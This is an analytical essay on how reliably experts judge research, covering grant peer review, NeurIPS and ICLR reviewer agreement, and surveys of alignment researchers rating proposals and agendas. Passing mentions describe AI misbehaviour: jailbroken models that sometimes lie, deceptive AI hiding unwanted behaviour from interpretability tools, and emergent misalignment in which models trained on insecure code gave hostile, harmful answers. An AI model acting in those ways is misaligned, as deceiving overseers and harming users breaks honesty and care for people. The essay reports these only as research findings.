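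NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference whose reviewers come from a field close to alignment, has run the same kind of test twice. In 2014 the organizers sent about a tenth of submissions to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the committees disagreed about 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process. One committee accepted 43 papers and the other 44, but only 22 papers were accepted by both, so rerunning the review would have replaced about half of the conference program.

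Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, repeated the experiment with 882 papers from the 2021 conference. The committees didn't know that anyone else was reviewing the same papers. They disagreed on 23.0% of them, compared with the 35.1% expected if both had accepted papers at random at the same rate. Again, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. The 23.0% slightly understates disagreement, because it counts as agreement the 118 papers whose authors withdrew them after seeing the first reviews. Without those papers, the committees disagreed on 26.6%.

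Some of these disagreements were mild. When the organizers later showed committee chairs the other committee's reviews, the chairs called the paper borderline in 48% of their replies. They stood by their own committee's decision in 45% and thought the other committee had been right in 7%. For 24 papers, though, each committee was unanimous and the two reached opposite decisions, so a funder with a single panel would have taken either result for a clear consensus.

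The two committees agreed least about the very best papers. They picked 29 and 25 papers for the conference's highlighted talks, and only three papers were on both lists, compared with about one expected by chance. Beygelzimer and colleagues point out that these choices also depend on how many people a paper might interest, which makes them more subjective. They still conclude that a more selective conference would be more arbitrary. A funder who wants to put all their money into the top one or two agendas on a list should expect that choice to be more arbitrary too.

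In the 2021 experiment, the two committees' average scores had a correlation of 0.575 before discussion. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) reports a mean of 3.88 public reviews per paper for that conference. Applying the Spearman-Brown formula in reverse to these numbers gives a single-reviewer reliability of 0.26, well inside the range for grants. If some papers had only three reviews before discussion, the figure would be a little higher.

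Cortes and Lawrence got a more favorable number for 2014. They split the variance of the scores into the paper's quality (1.28), the reviewer's severity (0.24) and the reviewer's own opinion of the paper (1.27). After correcting for severity, they concluded that about half of a typical score was opinion, which makes the reliability of one reviewer 0.50. They took this as a prediction of the correlation between the two committees' averages, which was 0.55. But 0.50 is the predicted correlation between two individual reviewers. If it were right, averages of three reviewers would have had a correlation of 0.75. The observed 0.55 implies a reliability of about 0.29 for one reviewer.

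A likely reason for the gap is that reviewers on the same committee talk to each other. When they revise their scores toward a common view, a statistical model counts the convergence as agreement about quality, but a separate committee won't share it. Huang found the same inflation at ICLR, another large machine learning conference. Across 36,113 papers from 2017 to 2025, the reliability of a single final score was between 0.38 and 0.58, depending on the year. Huang used the method to predict that two committees of four would disagree 21.9% of the time, less than the 26.6% observed at NeurIPS. Reliability figures based on post-discussion scores are too high for experts who rate agendas independently.

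Pairwise comparisons across many conferences give similar results. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) used reviews of 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences and found that a second reviewer preferred the same paper in a pair as the first 61.0% of the time. For random pairs without ties, that corresponds to a correlation of 0.34. People who know the papers thoroughly also disagree. Beygelzimer and colleagues report that when the NeurIPS organizers asked co-authors to rank the papers they had written together, the co-authors disagreed about a third of the time, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5.

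*Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) says that grant reviewers agree substantially less than journal referees do. But the conference figures suggest that reviewers agree only slightly more on finished papers than on proposals, if at all.

Seven years later, Cortes and Lawrence also checked how often the 2014 papers had been cited. For the 414 accepted papers they could match, the correlation between a paper's average score and its citations (on a logarithmic scale) was 0.05, with a standard error of about 0.05. They also traced 680 rejected papers to where they later appeared, and among these, papers with higher scores tended to have more citations. They concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

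Range restriction weakens that conclusion too, since nearly all the accepted papers had scored well and their scores had little room to differ. Citations measure popularity as well as worth. Still, the pattern fits the rest of the evidence that reviewers can tell weak work from decent work more reliably than they can rank good work.

### A range for one reviewer, and its limits for alignment agendas

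The table gives the reliability of one reviewer wherever reviewers had scored independently, or where the figure can be worked back to that point.

| Reviews | What the reviewers compared | Reliability of one reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| American Institute of Biological Sciences | 72 applications, full range | 0.37 |
| NIH | 2,076 applications, full range | 0.34 |
| US National Science Foundation | 150 proposals | 0.18–0.37 |
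| Four Norwegian funders | 24,690 applications | 0.18–0.29 |
| NeurIPS 2021 | 882 papers | about 0.26 |
| Austrian Science Fund | 8,329 applications | 0.26 |
| Australian Research Council | 2,331 applications, weakest fifth removed | 0.15–0.17 |
| NIH, 412-scientist experiment | 48 applications, half unfunded at first | 0.08 |
| NIH, Pier's experiment | 25 funded applications | 0 (at most about 0.14) |

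The evidence supports a single-reviewer reliability of roughly 0.2 to 0.35 for an unscreened pool of submissions. At that level, two reviewers agree on which of two random submissions is better 56% to 61% of the time, and the average of four independent reviewers' scores has a reliability of 0.5 to 0.68. A single-reviewer reliability of 0.1 or less is more realistic when the pool contains only strong candidates, and averaging four reviewers raises that to at most about 0.3.

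A list of established alignment agendas is probably closer to the second case. But agendas may differ more than grant applications do. Two applications to the same medical program usually share methods and aims, whereas interpretability and agent foundations have almost nothing in common. If some agendas are dead ends and experts can see it, scores will vary more between agendas and reliability will rise. Studies of grants or papers can't settle which effect is larger.

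A grant reviewer also reads a detailed plan with a budget and a named team, and the scientists in Forscher and colleagues' experiment had a month to review three such plans. Someone who rates an agenda often has little more than its name and a short description. Two experts scoring "interpretability" may therefore have different work in mind, which adds disagreement unrelated to the merits of any project.

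An agenda's rating also depends heavily on how much the problem matters and whether anyone can make progress on it. The NIH reviewers agreed least about importance and most about the investigator. An agenda has no single investigator, though its most famous supporters might sway raters.

NIH reviewers step aside when they have a conflict of interest, but alignment is a small field, and the people who know an agenda best are usually the ones working on it. Agreement will be lower than among grant reviewers if each expert favors their own line of work. If most of the panel works on the same agenda, they may agree very well, but the high reliability would partly reflect who was on the panel.

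## How far alignment researchers agree

Baig and colleagues made the most direct measurement of agreement among alignment researchers while building TASTE, a test of how well AI models judge safety research. The test's answer key could only come from the opinions of experienced researchers, so the team had to find out how often those researchers agree.

The team recruited ten people from the fellowship program MATS and the research center Constellation, all with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety. They judged 135 proposals written by the AI model Claude Opus 4.6, three for each of 45 research questions. To get realistic questions, the team gave the model 93 proposals that researchers had pitched to Anthropic's four-month fellowship and had it infer questions that might have prompted them. The team also added some questions of its own.

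Four researchers judged the three proposals for each question. Each first worked alone, scoring the proposals from 1 to 5 and rating their own confidence as weak, medium or strong. A 1 meant a typical idea from a language model, a 3 meant what a research fellow might suggest, and a 5 meant the work of an experienced full-time researcher. They had 90 minutes for five questions, or about six minutes per proposal. The four then split into two pairs. Each pair spent about twelve minutes per question discussing its disagreements, and then both members scored the proposals again.

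The two pairs never discussed the question with each other, so each pair's scores can be used to check the other's. The table covers cases where a researcher scored proposal A above proposal B. It shows how often the held-out raters (the members of the other pair) also preferred A, with the number of preferences in brackets.

| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
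| Weak | 56% (123) | 46% (114) |
| Medium | 49% (171) | 42% (174) |
| Strong | 59% (76) | 68% (65) |
| Any | 53% (370) | 49% (353) |

Overall agreement was 53% before discussion and 49% after it, while chance would give 50%. Agreement was clearly above chance only for judgments that researchers made after discussion and with strong confidence, where it reached 68%. These were 65 of 353 judgments, or 58 in a breakdown that leaves out ties.

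If those 58 judgments were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 56% to 80%. The true interval is wider, because the same proposals recur and one researcher supplied 30 of the judgments. That researcher's agreement with held-out raters rose only from 59% for all first-round judgments to 62% for the confident ones after discussion. The other six researchers who made strongly confident judgments agreed with held-out raters about 75% of the time, but they made only 28 such judgments in total.

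The proposals themselves explain some of the low agreement. One model wrote them all, and several rounds of automatic filtering had removed the weaker drafts, so 72% of the scores were a 2 or a 3. But researchers did no better on pairs of proposals for different questions, which could differ in subject as well as quality. Before discussion they agreed on about half of those too. (The held-out scores for such a pair often came from two people, which adds noise if one of them is harsher.)

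The arcsine formula converts 53% agreement to a correlation of about 0.09 between two researchers, and 68% to about 0.54. The first figure covers everything the researchers scored and the second only the minority of judgments they were confident in, so the difference doesn't show that agreement rose on the same judgments. Even if every judgment were independent, the intervals would be wide, running from slightly below zero to 0.26 for the first correlation and from 0.19 to 0.81 for the second.

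Both correlations are probably too high, because the agreement figures leave out ties. Tied proposals tend to be close in quality, so the remaining comparisons are easier. In the bell-curve model, with scores this spread out, 68% agreement on untied pairs implies a correlation closer to 0.33, and 53% implies about 0.05. A single researcher scoring a whole list of such proposals is therefore about as reliable as a grant reviewer scoring a pool of strong applications.

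### How filtering raises agreement to 77%

TASTE's headline figure of 77% human agreement covers only pairs that a confident researcher had scored at least two points apart after discussion, including pairs of proposals for different questions. It doesn't measure how often alignment researchers agree in general. There were 166 such pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them. The team then limited each proposal to ten appearances, which left 92 pairs. Held-out raters had a preference on 85 of these and agreed with the label 77% of the time.

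The two-point rule raised agreement from 64% to 79% among confident judgments of proposals for different questions. In the bell-curve model, two raters who agree on 64% of untied pairs should agree on about 72% of those that one of them scored two or more points apart. So about half of the rise comes from choosing easier pairs.

The 77% is also a loose estimate. For many of the pairs, no held-out researcher had scored both proposals, so the team drew the two scores separately from people who had rated one or the other. In their summary of the work, Baig and colleagues give a stricter figure of 83%, based on only 50 of the 92 pairs, for which another researcher had scored both proposals. When they randomly varied which pairs to drop under the ten-appearance limit, the estimate ranged from 70% to 82%. Two researchers supplied 65 of the 92 labels (38 and 27), so the labels mostly reflect their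 taste.

This filtering makes sense for a benchmark, since there's no point in marking a model wrong on a question that divides the experts. A funder can't filter this way, because they have to decide on every agenda on the list, including those nobody feels sure about. After discussion, researchers expressed 353 preferences between proposals for the same question, and only 19 of these passed both the confidence rule and the two-point rule.

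In the same project, four of the ten researchers also judged proposals for another 24 questions, which the team had generated slightly differently, and agreed much less. The team attributed this to lower-quality data and left these ratings out of the benchmark. They may be right, but leaving out data because people disagreed makes agreement look higher than it is. In another exercise, researchers compared longer proposals without discussing them or reporting their confidence, and agreement was again about 50%.

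### What the researchers disagreed about

Baig's team recorded the discussions and used an AI model to summarize them, draw up a list of causes and assign a main cause to each of 129 disagreements.

| Main cause of the disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique will generalize | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
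| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know about relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both researchers found the text confusing | 6% |
| It was unclear how far the proposal answered the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

Misreadings, unfamiliar earlier work, confusing text and unclear fit with the question add up to 37%. Clearer write-ups and more reading time might remove most of these problems. If we crudely assume that they make up 37% of rater error, removing them all would raise reliability only from 0.09 to about 0.14, and two researchers would still agree on just 54% of pairs.

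A funder can deal with the 21% that comes from different weights by asking experts to score importance, tractability and novelty separately, then choosing the weights itself. On the same crude assumption, this further step would bring reliability to about 0.19, twice the original figure, without requiring any expert to change their mind about the research. The funder would then be responsible for the weights, which seems right, since how much to value novelty depends partly on what the money is for.

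Researchers disagreed about a plan to check whether jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) leave detectable traces. One researcher ranked it first as a simple step that later work could build on. Another thought it lacked novelty and preferred a rival plan, citing research that jailbroken models sometimes lie. After the discussion, the first researcher gave both plans a 3 but still nominally preferred the original choice, and the second didn't switch either. Nobody had misread anything, and more reading time probably wouldn't have changed their preferences.

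Different expectations about facts are the largest named cause of disagreement and the most promising one for further work. If two experts disagree because one expects a technique to generalize and the other doesn't, an experiment might settle the question, whereas a third opinion would only outvote one of them. Baig and colleagues recommend that future studies have researchers rate proposals in their own narrower fields. The Norwegian data on grant reviews give some reason to doubt that this would help, since specialists disagreed more than general panel members did.

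### Discussion compared with averaging

Discussion takes more time than averaging two scores, so Baig's team tested whether it works any better. Before discussion, researchers' strongly confident judgments matched held-out raters 59% of the time. When the team averaged each researcher's scores for those judgments with their discussion partner's, the match was 57%. Strongly confident judgments made after discussion matched 68% of the time. The team concluded that discussion adds information that the separate scores don't contain.

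The data are too limited to support that conclusion. At this level of agreement, averaging two people's scores should raise 59% only to about 61%. The averaged figure comes from 44 judgments and has a standard error of about seven points, so the test couldn't have detected an improvement that small. The nine-point gap between 59% and 68% is also only about one standard error.

After discussion, researchers reported their confidence again. Agreement rose on strongly confident judgments but fell from 56% to 46% on weakly confident ones and from 49% to 42% on those in between, and overall it didn't improve. These figures suggest another possible explanation for the rise, which is that discussion mainly taught researchers which of their opinions would hold up, and they moved the doubtful ones into the lower categories. A funder could still give more weight to scores that experts hold with strong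 confidence after hearing objections, but most of the list would be judged no better than before.

### Arguments may be easier to rate than plans

Some of the same difficulties arise in philosophy, where experts also have no answer key. For *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) had experts rate 951 critiques of short position texts on topics including AI safety, decision theory and ethics. They reasoned that people who disagree about whether utilitarianism is true can often agree about whether a particular objection to it is good, especially if they judge specific qualities such as clarity and correctness.

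Their raters seem to have agreed fairly well. On scales from 0 to 1, three of them differed from the main rater's first scores by 0.14 to 0.16 on average, in a measure that combined an overall score with scores for particular qualities. Four people gave one critique of approval voting, a system in which voters can support several candidates, overall scores of 0.35, 0.35, 0.27 and 0.29.

Average distances can't be converted into a reliability coefficient, and agreement was easier here than in TASTE because the raters were close collaborators working from a detailed rubric and the critiques varied greatly in quality. Cooper and colleagues note that the AI-written critiques were disproportionately weak and that the long ones they wrote themselves were almost always strong.

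Their argument is still relevant to research agendas because an agenda's rating, like a verdict on utilitarianism, is an overall conclusion. The rating combines a view of the problem, a forecast of whether the approach will work and a guess about the people who will do it. Researchers might agree more about each of the main objections to an agenda than about its overall score. But separate criteria can be hard to tell apart. Cooper's raters often couldn't tell whether a critique made a strong point about a side issue or a weak point about a central one, so the team advises multiplying the scores for strength and centrality instead of using either alone.

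### Ratings of whole research areas

O'Brien and colleagues asked 53 experts to rate research areas roughly as broad as agendas. The survey listed 105 areas, and the experts rated them for importance and for tractability, meaning how much progress more funding would bring. They gave 546 assessments, about five per area. The team dropped 29 areas that had two or fewer ratings on either question, ranked the other 76 by the product of their average importance and tractability ratings, and advised reading the results as directional.

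The top-ranked area was forecasting which new abilities AI models will gain as they grow. Three people rated its importance, all giving it a 5, and four rated its tractability. Eight of the 15 areas the survey lists as most promising had only three or four ratings on at least one of these two questions, so one more respondent could reorder the top of the list.

The team published variances for 15 areas, mostly those where respondents agreed most or least. Averaged over the two questions, the variances range from 0.29 for detecting hidden capabilities in models to 2.80 for building verifiable and robust AI architectures. Respondents agreed most about work on evaluation and monitoring, while several of the most disputed areas concerned secure hardware and data centers.

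Feature and circuit analysis, the part of interpretability that tries to identify what a model's internal components compute, was the second most disputed area. Seven experts gave it an average importance of 3.43, with a variance of 2.95. The standard error of an average is the square root of the variance divided by the number of ratings:

√(2.95 / 7) ≈ 0.65

The interval of two standard errors on either side of the mean runs from 2.1 to 4.7, and all but a few of the 76 areas have an average importance in that range. By contrast, 16 experts rated the importance of detecting hidden capabilities, and their ratings had a variance of 0.38, so the standard error is only about 0.15.

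Only two sets of seven whole-number scores have that average and variance: 5, 5, 4, 4, 4, 1, 1 and 5, 5, 5, 4, 2, 2, 1. Neither includes a 3, so the experts were split between enthusiasts and skeptics of feature and circuit analysis. A funder who follows Karnofsky would closely examine the enthusiasts' reasons, and one who follows Lee would ask both sides for their assumptions before averaging any scores.

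The survey doesn't report a reliability, but its table of results allows a rough estimate. The 76 average importance scores have a variance of about 0.44. Some of that is chance, because many of the averages come from three or four people. If experts' scores for a typical area have a variance of about 1.0, which is a guess between the published extremes, chance would contribute about 0.19. That leaves 0.25 for real differences between areas, so the reliability of one expert's score would be 0.25/1.25 = 0.2. A typical variance of 0.8 would give 0.26, and 1.2 would give 0.15.

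These figures are in the same range as those for grant reviewers, and they depend heavily on the lowest-rated areas. Four of these are in the theory of deep learning, which tries to explain mathematically why neural networks learn. Each had three ratings, probably from the same three people. Without those four areas, the estimate drops from 0.20 to about 0.13, so part of the apparent agreement, as with grants, is about what to leave out.

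Respondents saw only the areas within the categories they had picked. O'Brien's team had mainly invited researchers whose papers it cited as examples of work in each area, so many respondents may have been scoring their own line of research. 52 of the 53 respondents gave at least one area a 4 or more on both questions. The responses were anonymous, so the team couldn't check whether people favored their own work.

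Different people rated different areas, which could bias the reliability estimate in either direction. If one area attracted harsh raters and another generous ones, their difference in harshness would look like a difference between the areas, and the estimate would be too high. If everybody scored their own area generously, real differences between areas would look smaller, and the estimate would be too low. Having the same people rate every area would avoid the first problem, but they would have to judge areas they know less well.

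### Researchers know the average opinion

Researchers can disagree a lot and still know what their colleagues think on average. In 2024 AE Studio, a company that pursues neglected approaches to alignment, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers, most of them under 30. It recruited nearly all of them through posts on two online forums and promised to donate $40 to charity for each eligible response. Respondents rated how promising they found various research directions, then predicted the community's overall ratings.

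AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that respondents' predictions of their colleagues' views on research approaches were impressively accurate. Interpretability and evaluations of AI models ranked highest, followed by practical work on current systems, such as preventing deception. Using AI to solve alignment ranked lower, and theoretical work lower still. But respondents wrongly thought that most of their colleagues expected human-level AI within five years, and that most saw safety research and work on AI capabilities as incompatible.

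People can accurately predict a group's average rating even when its members agree little with each other. If one researcher's ratings have a reliability of 0.05, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the average of 125 independent researchers' ratings a reliability of 0.87. A community of that size can therefore have a stable ranking of research directions even though any two members would often order them differently. Members learn this ranking from conversations, job openings and funding announcements.

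An expert who knows the community's ranking can repeat it instead of forming an opinion. If ten experts do this, they will agree closely, but a funder will learn only what the community already believed. AE Studio suspects that evaluations and interpretability are popular because people can quickly make visible, measurable and prestigious progress on them. AE Studio has a reason to favor this explanation, since its own preferred work would mostly fall into the unpopular theoretical group. Respondents generally didn't think that current research was on track to solve alignment or that existing agendas covered the plausible approaches well, so a high rating may only have meant that an agenda seemed better than the alternatives.

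### Splits over forecasts and values

In February 2026, 59 leaders in AI safety and existential risk answered a survey before attending a summit on existential risk. They rated whether the community should put more or fewer resources into each of several problems, from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more"). The average for takeover by misaligned AI, the problem that most alignment research addresses, was −0.14, or roughly "about the same".

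The respondents behind that average were split by forecast. Those who saw a 50% chance of AI that could do over 90% of jobs by 2032 or earlier leaned toward spending more on misalignment, and those who put that date later leaned clearly toward spending less. These look like separate camps within the panel, and a funder could weight them by its own view of how soon such AI will arrive. The ratings will also shift as forecasts change, so a funder shouldn't rely on old ratings for long.

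The leaders agreed most about AI-enabled takeover by people, such as a permanent authoritarian state, with 43 of the 59 wanting more resources to address it. But some of them had already read memos by colleagues arguing for this, so their answers weren't fully independent. The question also left unclear whether the total budget was fixed. Leaders who assumed it was had to mark something down to mark anything up, while those who imagined a growing budget could ask for more of everything. Some of the apparent disagreement about misalignment may come from these different assumptions.

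Different panels can give opposite answers. In 2026 CaML (Compassion Aligned Machine Learning), which works on getting AI systems to care about all sentient beings, asked 14 researchers, and then the wider community through an online forum, to rate 14 statements. One statement was that, at the margin, preventing futures with astronomical suffering matters more than preventing existential catastrophe. On a scale from −5 to +5, the researchers averaged +1.2 and the community −1.2.

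The researchers also disagreed among themselves. Their answers to that statement had a standard deviation of 3.2, about what we'd see if every point on the scale were chosen equally often. CaML says that most of its panel focused on astronomical suffering, so it isn't surprising that their answers differed from the community's. A funder who consulted only one of the two groups might not have known how much its composition mattered.

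Another of CaML's statements, that deceptive AI systems will be able to hide unwanted behavior from interpretability tools, comes closer to rating an agenda. In the community, 84% agreed, but the researchers' answers were nearly balanced, with an average of +0.4 and a standard deviation of 2.6. Some said it would depend on details such as whether developers train a model in ways that reward it for evading the tools. A more specific statement might have produced more agreement, and the same probably goes for a one-line description of an agenda.

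### Nobody has compared two panels

No published study appears to have had two independent panels of alignment researchers rate the same list of agendas. TASTE used independent raters, but they judged proposals rather than agendas. O'Brien's survey covered something close to agendas but didn't compare one group of raters with another.

The missing study would be fairly easy to run. Two panels of ten researchers could score the same agendas from the same one-page descriptions, without seeing anyone else's scores. The two panels' average scores should have a correlation of about 0.71 if a single researcher's reliability is 0.2, and about 0.34 if it is 0.05. With only ten agendas, chance could easily obscure the difference between those results, but with thirty the study would usually be able to tell them apart.

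## Whether expert judgments predict research results

If two panels of alignment researchers ranked agendas alike, a funder would still need to know whether the top-ranked agendas are worth more. Testing this requires recording judgments in advance and measuring results later. Grant agencies have done this for many thousands of projects, and machine learning researchers have done it for a few dozen ideas, but alignment researchers have hardly begun.

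### NIH scores and later citations

The largest test followed more than 130,000 R01 grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. In *The Effect of Public Funding on Research Output*, Gush, Jaffe and colleagues (2015) call it the most thorough study of referees' scores they found. They report that grants with scores one standard deviation worse led to 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer publications and 14% fewer patents. These figures control for each applicant's publications, past grants, career stage and institution, so the scores helped predict results beyond what the applicants' records could.

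Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalyzed the same data but kept only the 102,740 grants that scored in the best 20%, because NIH now rarely funds applications outside that range. Among these grants, scores accounted for about 1% of the variance in citations. When a grant with above-median citations was compared with one below the median, the more cited grant had the better score about 54% of the time. Of the 1,987 grants with the best possible score, 17% received no citations. Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers could identify the top 20% of applications and NIH could choose among them at random.

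These seemingly contradictory results mostly describe the same weak relationship in different ways. In Fang's sample, each percentile point of improvement was associated with about 9.6 more citations. The scores had a standard deviation of about 5.6 points, so grants that scored one standard deviation better averaged about 54 more citations. Citations varied far more than that among grants with the same score, with a standard deviation of about 600. Dividing 54 by 600 gives a correlation of 0.09, which means that scores explain just under 1% of the variation in citations. At that correlation, the better-scored of two random grants gets more citations about 53% of the time. An agency that makes thousands of awards will see a clear difference in average citations, but if a funder compares only two grants, the difference will be mostly luck.

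The range of scores studied also affects the results. Fang and colleagues removed the weaker grants, which probably included some that the reviewers had rightly marked down. Among the grants they kept, only those scored 2 or better had clearly more citations than the rest.

Both analyses also lack the applications that NIH rejected. Lindner and Nakamura (2015), in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, argue that such data therefore can't be used to test whether review scores predict results. In their example, scores on a screening test for pilots had a correlation of 0.64 with success in training among all applicants, but only 0.18 among the 13% with the best scores.

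The low-scoring applications that NIH funds aren't a representative sample either. Lindner and Nakamura found that about 15% of awards in 2007 and 2008 went to applications that would not have been funded on score alone. Staff picked these because they seemed better than others with similar scores, and often negotiated changes before funding them. If the staff chose well, these grants did better than their scores would suggest, which makes the scores look less predictive than they are.

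We can roughly correct for the missing applications. If scores follow a bell curve, those in the top fifth are a little less than half as spread out as those in the whole pool. A correlation of 0.09 in the top fifth then corresponds to a still weak correlation of about 0.19 across all applications, assuming that a given improvement in score goes with the same increase in citations at every score level.

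Smaller studies of funded work have had mixed results. *The Validation of Peer Review through Research Impact Measures* (Gallo, Carpenter and colleagues, 2014) found a moderate correlation between reviewers' scores and citations for 227 projects chosen from 2,063 applications. *Factors influencing the scientific performance of Momentum grant holders*, a study of 117 research groups, reported correlations of −0.12 to 0.09 between reviewers' average scores and several measures of publication.

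### Following the work that reviewers turned down

Studies that also follow unfunded applicants avoid part of this problem. Gallo and Glisson (2018), in *External Tests of Peer Review Validity Via Impact Measures*, reviewed 48 studies of whether review decisions matched later or earlier performance. Of those that included unfunded applicants, 91% found at least some validity, though many of the effects were small. But money helps people do research, so funded applicants could outperform unfunded ones even if the panel had chosen at random.

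New Zealand's Marsden Fund kept its panels' rankings of losing proposals, which allowed Gush and colleagues to separate the effect of the money from the panels' skill at choosing. They tracked the publications and citations of the teams behind 1,263 proposals, 41% of which won funding. After controlling for rank and past performance, they found that funding raised a team's citation-weighted output by 22–26%. A proposal's rank had no consistent relationship with its team's later success.

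Range restriction also weakens this result, because the panels had already rejected 71–84% of applicants after reading a one-page summary. Gush and colleagues counted everything the team members published, whether or not it came from the proposed project. The average researcher on these teams made six proposals between 2000 and 2012, so a panel could have judged one proposal perfectly and still seemed to predict little.

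Machine learning conferences publish the scores of many papers they reject, which allowed Wang (2026) to study 10,625 rejected ICLR submissions in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*. Wang ranked each year's rejected papers by average score and selected enough of the top papers to expand the conference by 10%. These papers later ranked 6.6 percentile points higher in citations than rejected papers drawn at random. The advantage was 10.7 points when Wang selected only enough papers to expand the conference by 1%.

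These gains imply a correlation of about 0.13 between average scores and citations among the rejected papers. The 10% expansion used roughly the top-scoring fifteenth of them. If scores followed a bell curve, this group's scores would average almost two standard deviations above the mean. Its advantage of 6.6 points was about a quarter of a standard deviation in citations, and a quarter divided by two is about 0.13. The reviewers saw finished papers, including the results, which are easier to judge than a plan.

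Wang mainly wanted to test an idea close to Karnofsky's, that one enthusiast may see what a panel misses. The Danish foundation Villum Fonden already lets each reviewer guarantee funding for one proposal, a rule known as a golden ticket. Wang imitated this by ranking rejected papers by how far the highest score exceeded the second highest, after adjusting for the average. The papers chosen this way did no better than a random draw (the estimate was 1.1 points worse, with an interval from 3.6 worse to 1.0 better). Wang also compared 698 pairs of papers with the same average score, where only one paper in each pair had a reviewer who rated it good enough to accept. The papers with such a reviewer and those without were cited almost equally often.

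This is the best available evidence against following a lone enthusiast, but it isn't conclusive. A reviewer with a single ticket might save it for something exceptional, whereas a reviewer can give a high score without giving anything up. Wang could verify later citations for only 70% of the rejected papers. Karnofsky's argument also depends on rare, enormous successes, which may barely affect the average citation percentile.

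Whether reviewers work on a proposal's topic may matter more than how strongly they feel about the proposal. In *Expert predictions and errors in research funding decisions*, Franzoni, Guerini and Stanaj (2024) studied 16,636 evaluations of 5,769 proposals to the Novo Nordisk Foundation. They measured expertise by comparing each proposal's text with the reviewer's own publications. Overall, scores predicted later publications and citations poorly. Scores from reviewers who worked on the proposal's topic were strong predictors, but scores from other reviewers were not, even if they had published in *Science* or *Nature*.

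In the Norwegian data, hand-picked specialists disagreed more than general panel members. Together, the two studies suggest that a panel can be less reliable but more valid, though the studies covered different funders and defined expertise differently.

The specialists at the Novo Nordisk Foundation had a weakness, too. Their lowest scores were accurate, but their highest scores often went to projects that disappointed. Franzoni and colleagues don't know whether these reviewers overrated the importance of their own field or were trying to steer money toward it. In alignment, where the people who know an agenda best usually work on it, this is a reason to take their criticism of a project more seriously than their praise. (The outcomes again come only from funded proposals. The statistical correction assumes that a reviewer's workload affects which proposals win but has nothing to do with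 how well the research turns out.)

### Predicting experiments in machine learning

An experiment gives a clearer answer than citations do, at least to a narrow question. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked 25 natural language processing researchers to predict which of two competing methods from published papers had performed better on a set of benchmarks. Five researchers were assigned to each of five topics, one of which was alignment. The researchers had written 19 papers each on average and spent about nine minutes on each prediction.

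The majority vote of the five experts was right for 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%). With so few pairs, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% to 63%. The experts could therefore have had some skill, up to a correlation of about 0.4 in the bell-curve model, but the study found no sign of it.

Wen and colleagues also picked the best expert on each topic, and these five together were right 60% of the time. They present this as a ceiling on human performance because they chose the experts using the same pairs. But if five people tossed coins for nine pairs, the luckiest would do better than that, getting about 69% right on average. A funder would need a much longer track record than nine predictions to identify an exceptional judge on a panel.

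The experts agreed with each other slightly more than they would have by chance, but what they had in common didn't help them pick the winners. Individual predictions matched the majority 75% of the time, compared with the 69% expected if all five had guessed at random. The chance level is above 50% because each person's vote counts toward the majority. The 75% figure implies that two experts agreed on between 55% and 63% of the pairs.

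The results could be predicted to some extent from the descriptions. Wen and colleagues trained the language model GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and gave it a tool for finding related papers. It was right for 64% of the 45 pairs and 77% of the full test set of 1,585. Before training, it had done no better than chance. One difference between the trained model and the experts is that the model had thousands of correct answers to learn from, while alignment researchers get few.

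Published methods are a selected sample, because somebody thought each one worth writing up. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) avoided this selection by having ideas carried out regardless of their ratings. They took 43 ideas for new ways of prompting language models, 19 written by human experts and 24 by an AI model, and randomly assigned them to researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours each running the experiments and writing a short paper. Reviewers had rated every idea beforehand, and 58 reviewers then scored the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from.

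Overall scores before and after the work correlated at 0.16 for the human ideas and −0.09 for the AI ideas. The correlation for the two groups combined was about 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.30 to 0.33. The reviewers' predictions of how effective the methods would be were little better, with correlations of 0.02 for the human ideas and 0.17 for the AI ideas.

Noise in both sets of scores partly explains the low correlation. If each average score had a reliability of 0.6, which is typical for four or five conference reviewers, even perfect foresight would produce a correlation of only 0.6. After correcting for that much noise, the experiment is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from zero to about 0.5.

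Before the experiments, reviewers expected the AI ideas to be more effective than the human ones, rating them 6.0 out of 10 on average against 4.8. Afterward, the AI ideas averaged 4.1 and the human ideas still averaged 4.8. The final difference could be due to chance, but the much larger fall for AI ideas was statistically significant. Si and colleagues found that reviewers of the proposals had often assumed the method would work, and had overlooked missing comparisons and high costs that became obvious once someone ran the experiments.

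Averaging more reviewers' judgments wouldn't have removed this shared mistake. The mistake is also relevant to TASTE, because all of its proposals were written by AI. It is less likely with established agendas, because people have already spent years running into their practical difficulties.

### Surprises and reversals in alignment

Alignment researchers have rarely recorded predictions before seeing results. An exception is the 2025 work on emergent misalignment by Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues. They trained language models to write insecure code without warning the user, and found that the models also gave hostile and harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Before publishing, they asked researchers how surprising they would find each item on a list of possible experimental results, which included the real ones. The researchers found the real results very surprising.

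That is evidence that experts' understanding of how training shapes a model's behavior had a serious gap. It is weaker evidence of how often their predictions fail, because a finding that everyone had expected would have attracted much less attention. No one had asked these researchers which agendas deserved money, either. To measure how well they predict results, someone would need to collect their forecasts for a set of planned experiments and report every result, including the unsurprising ones.

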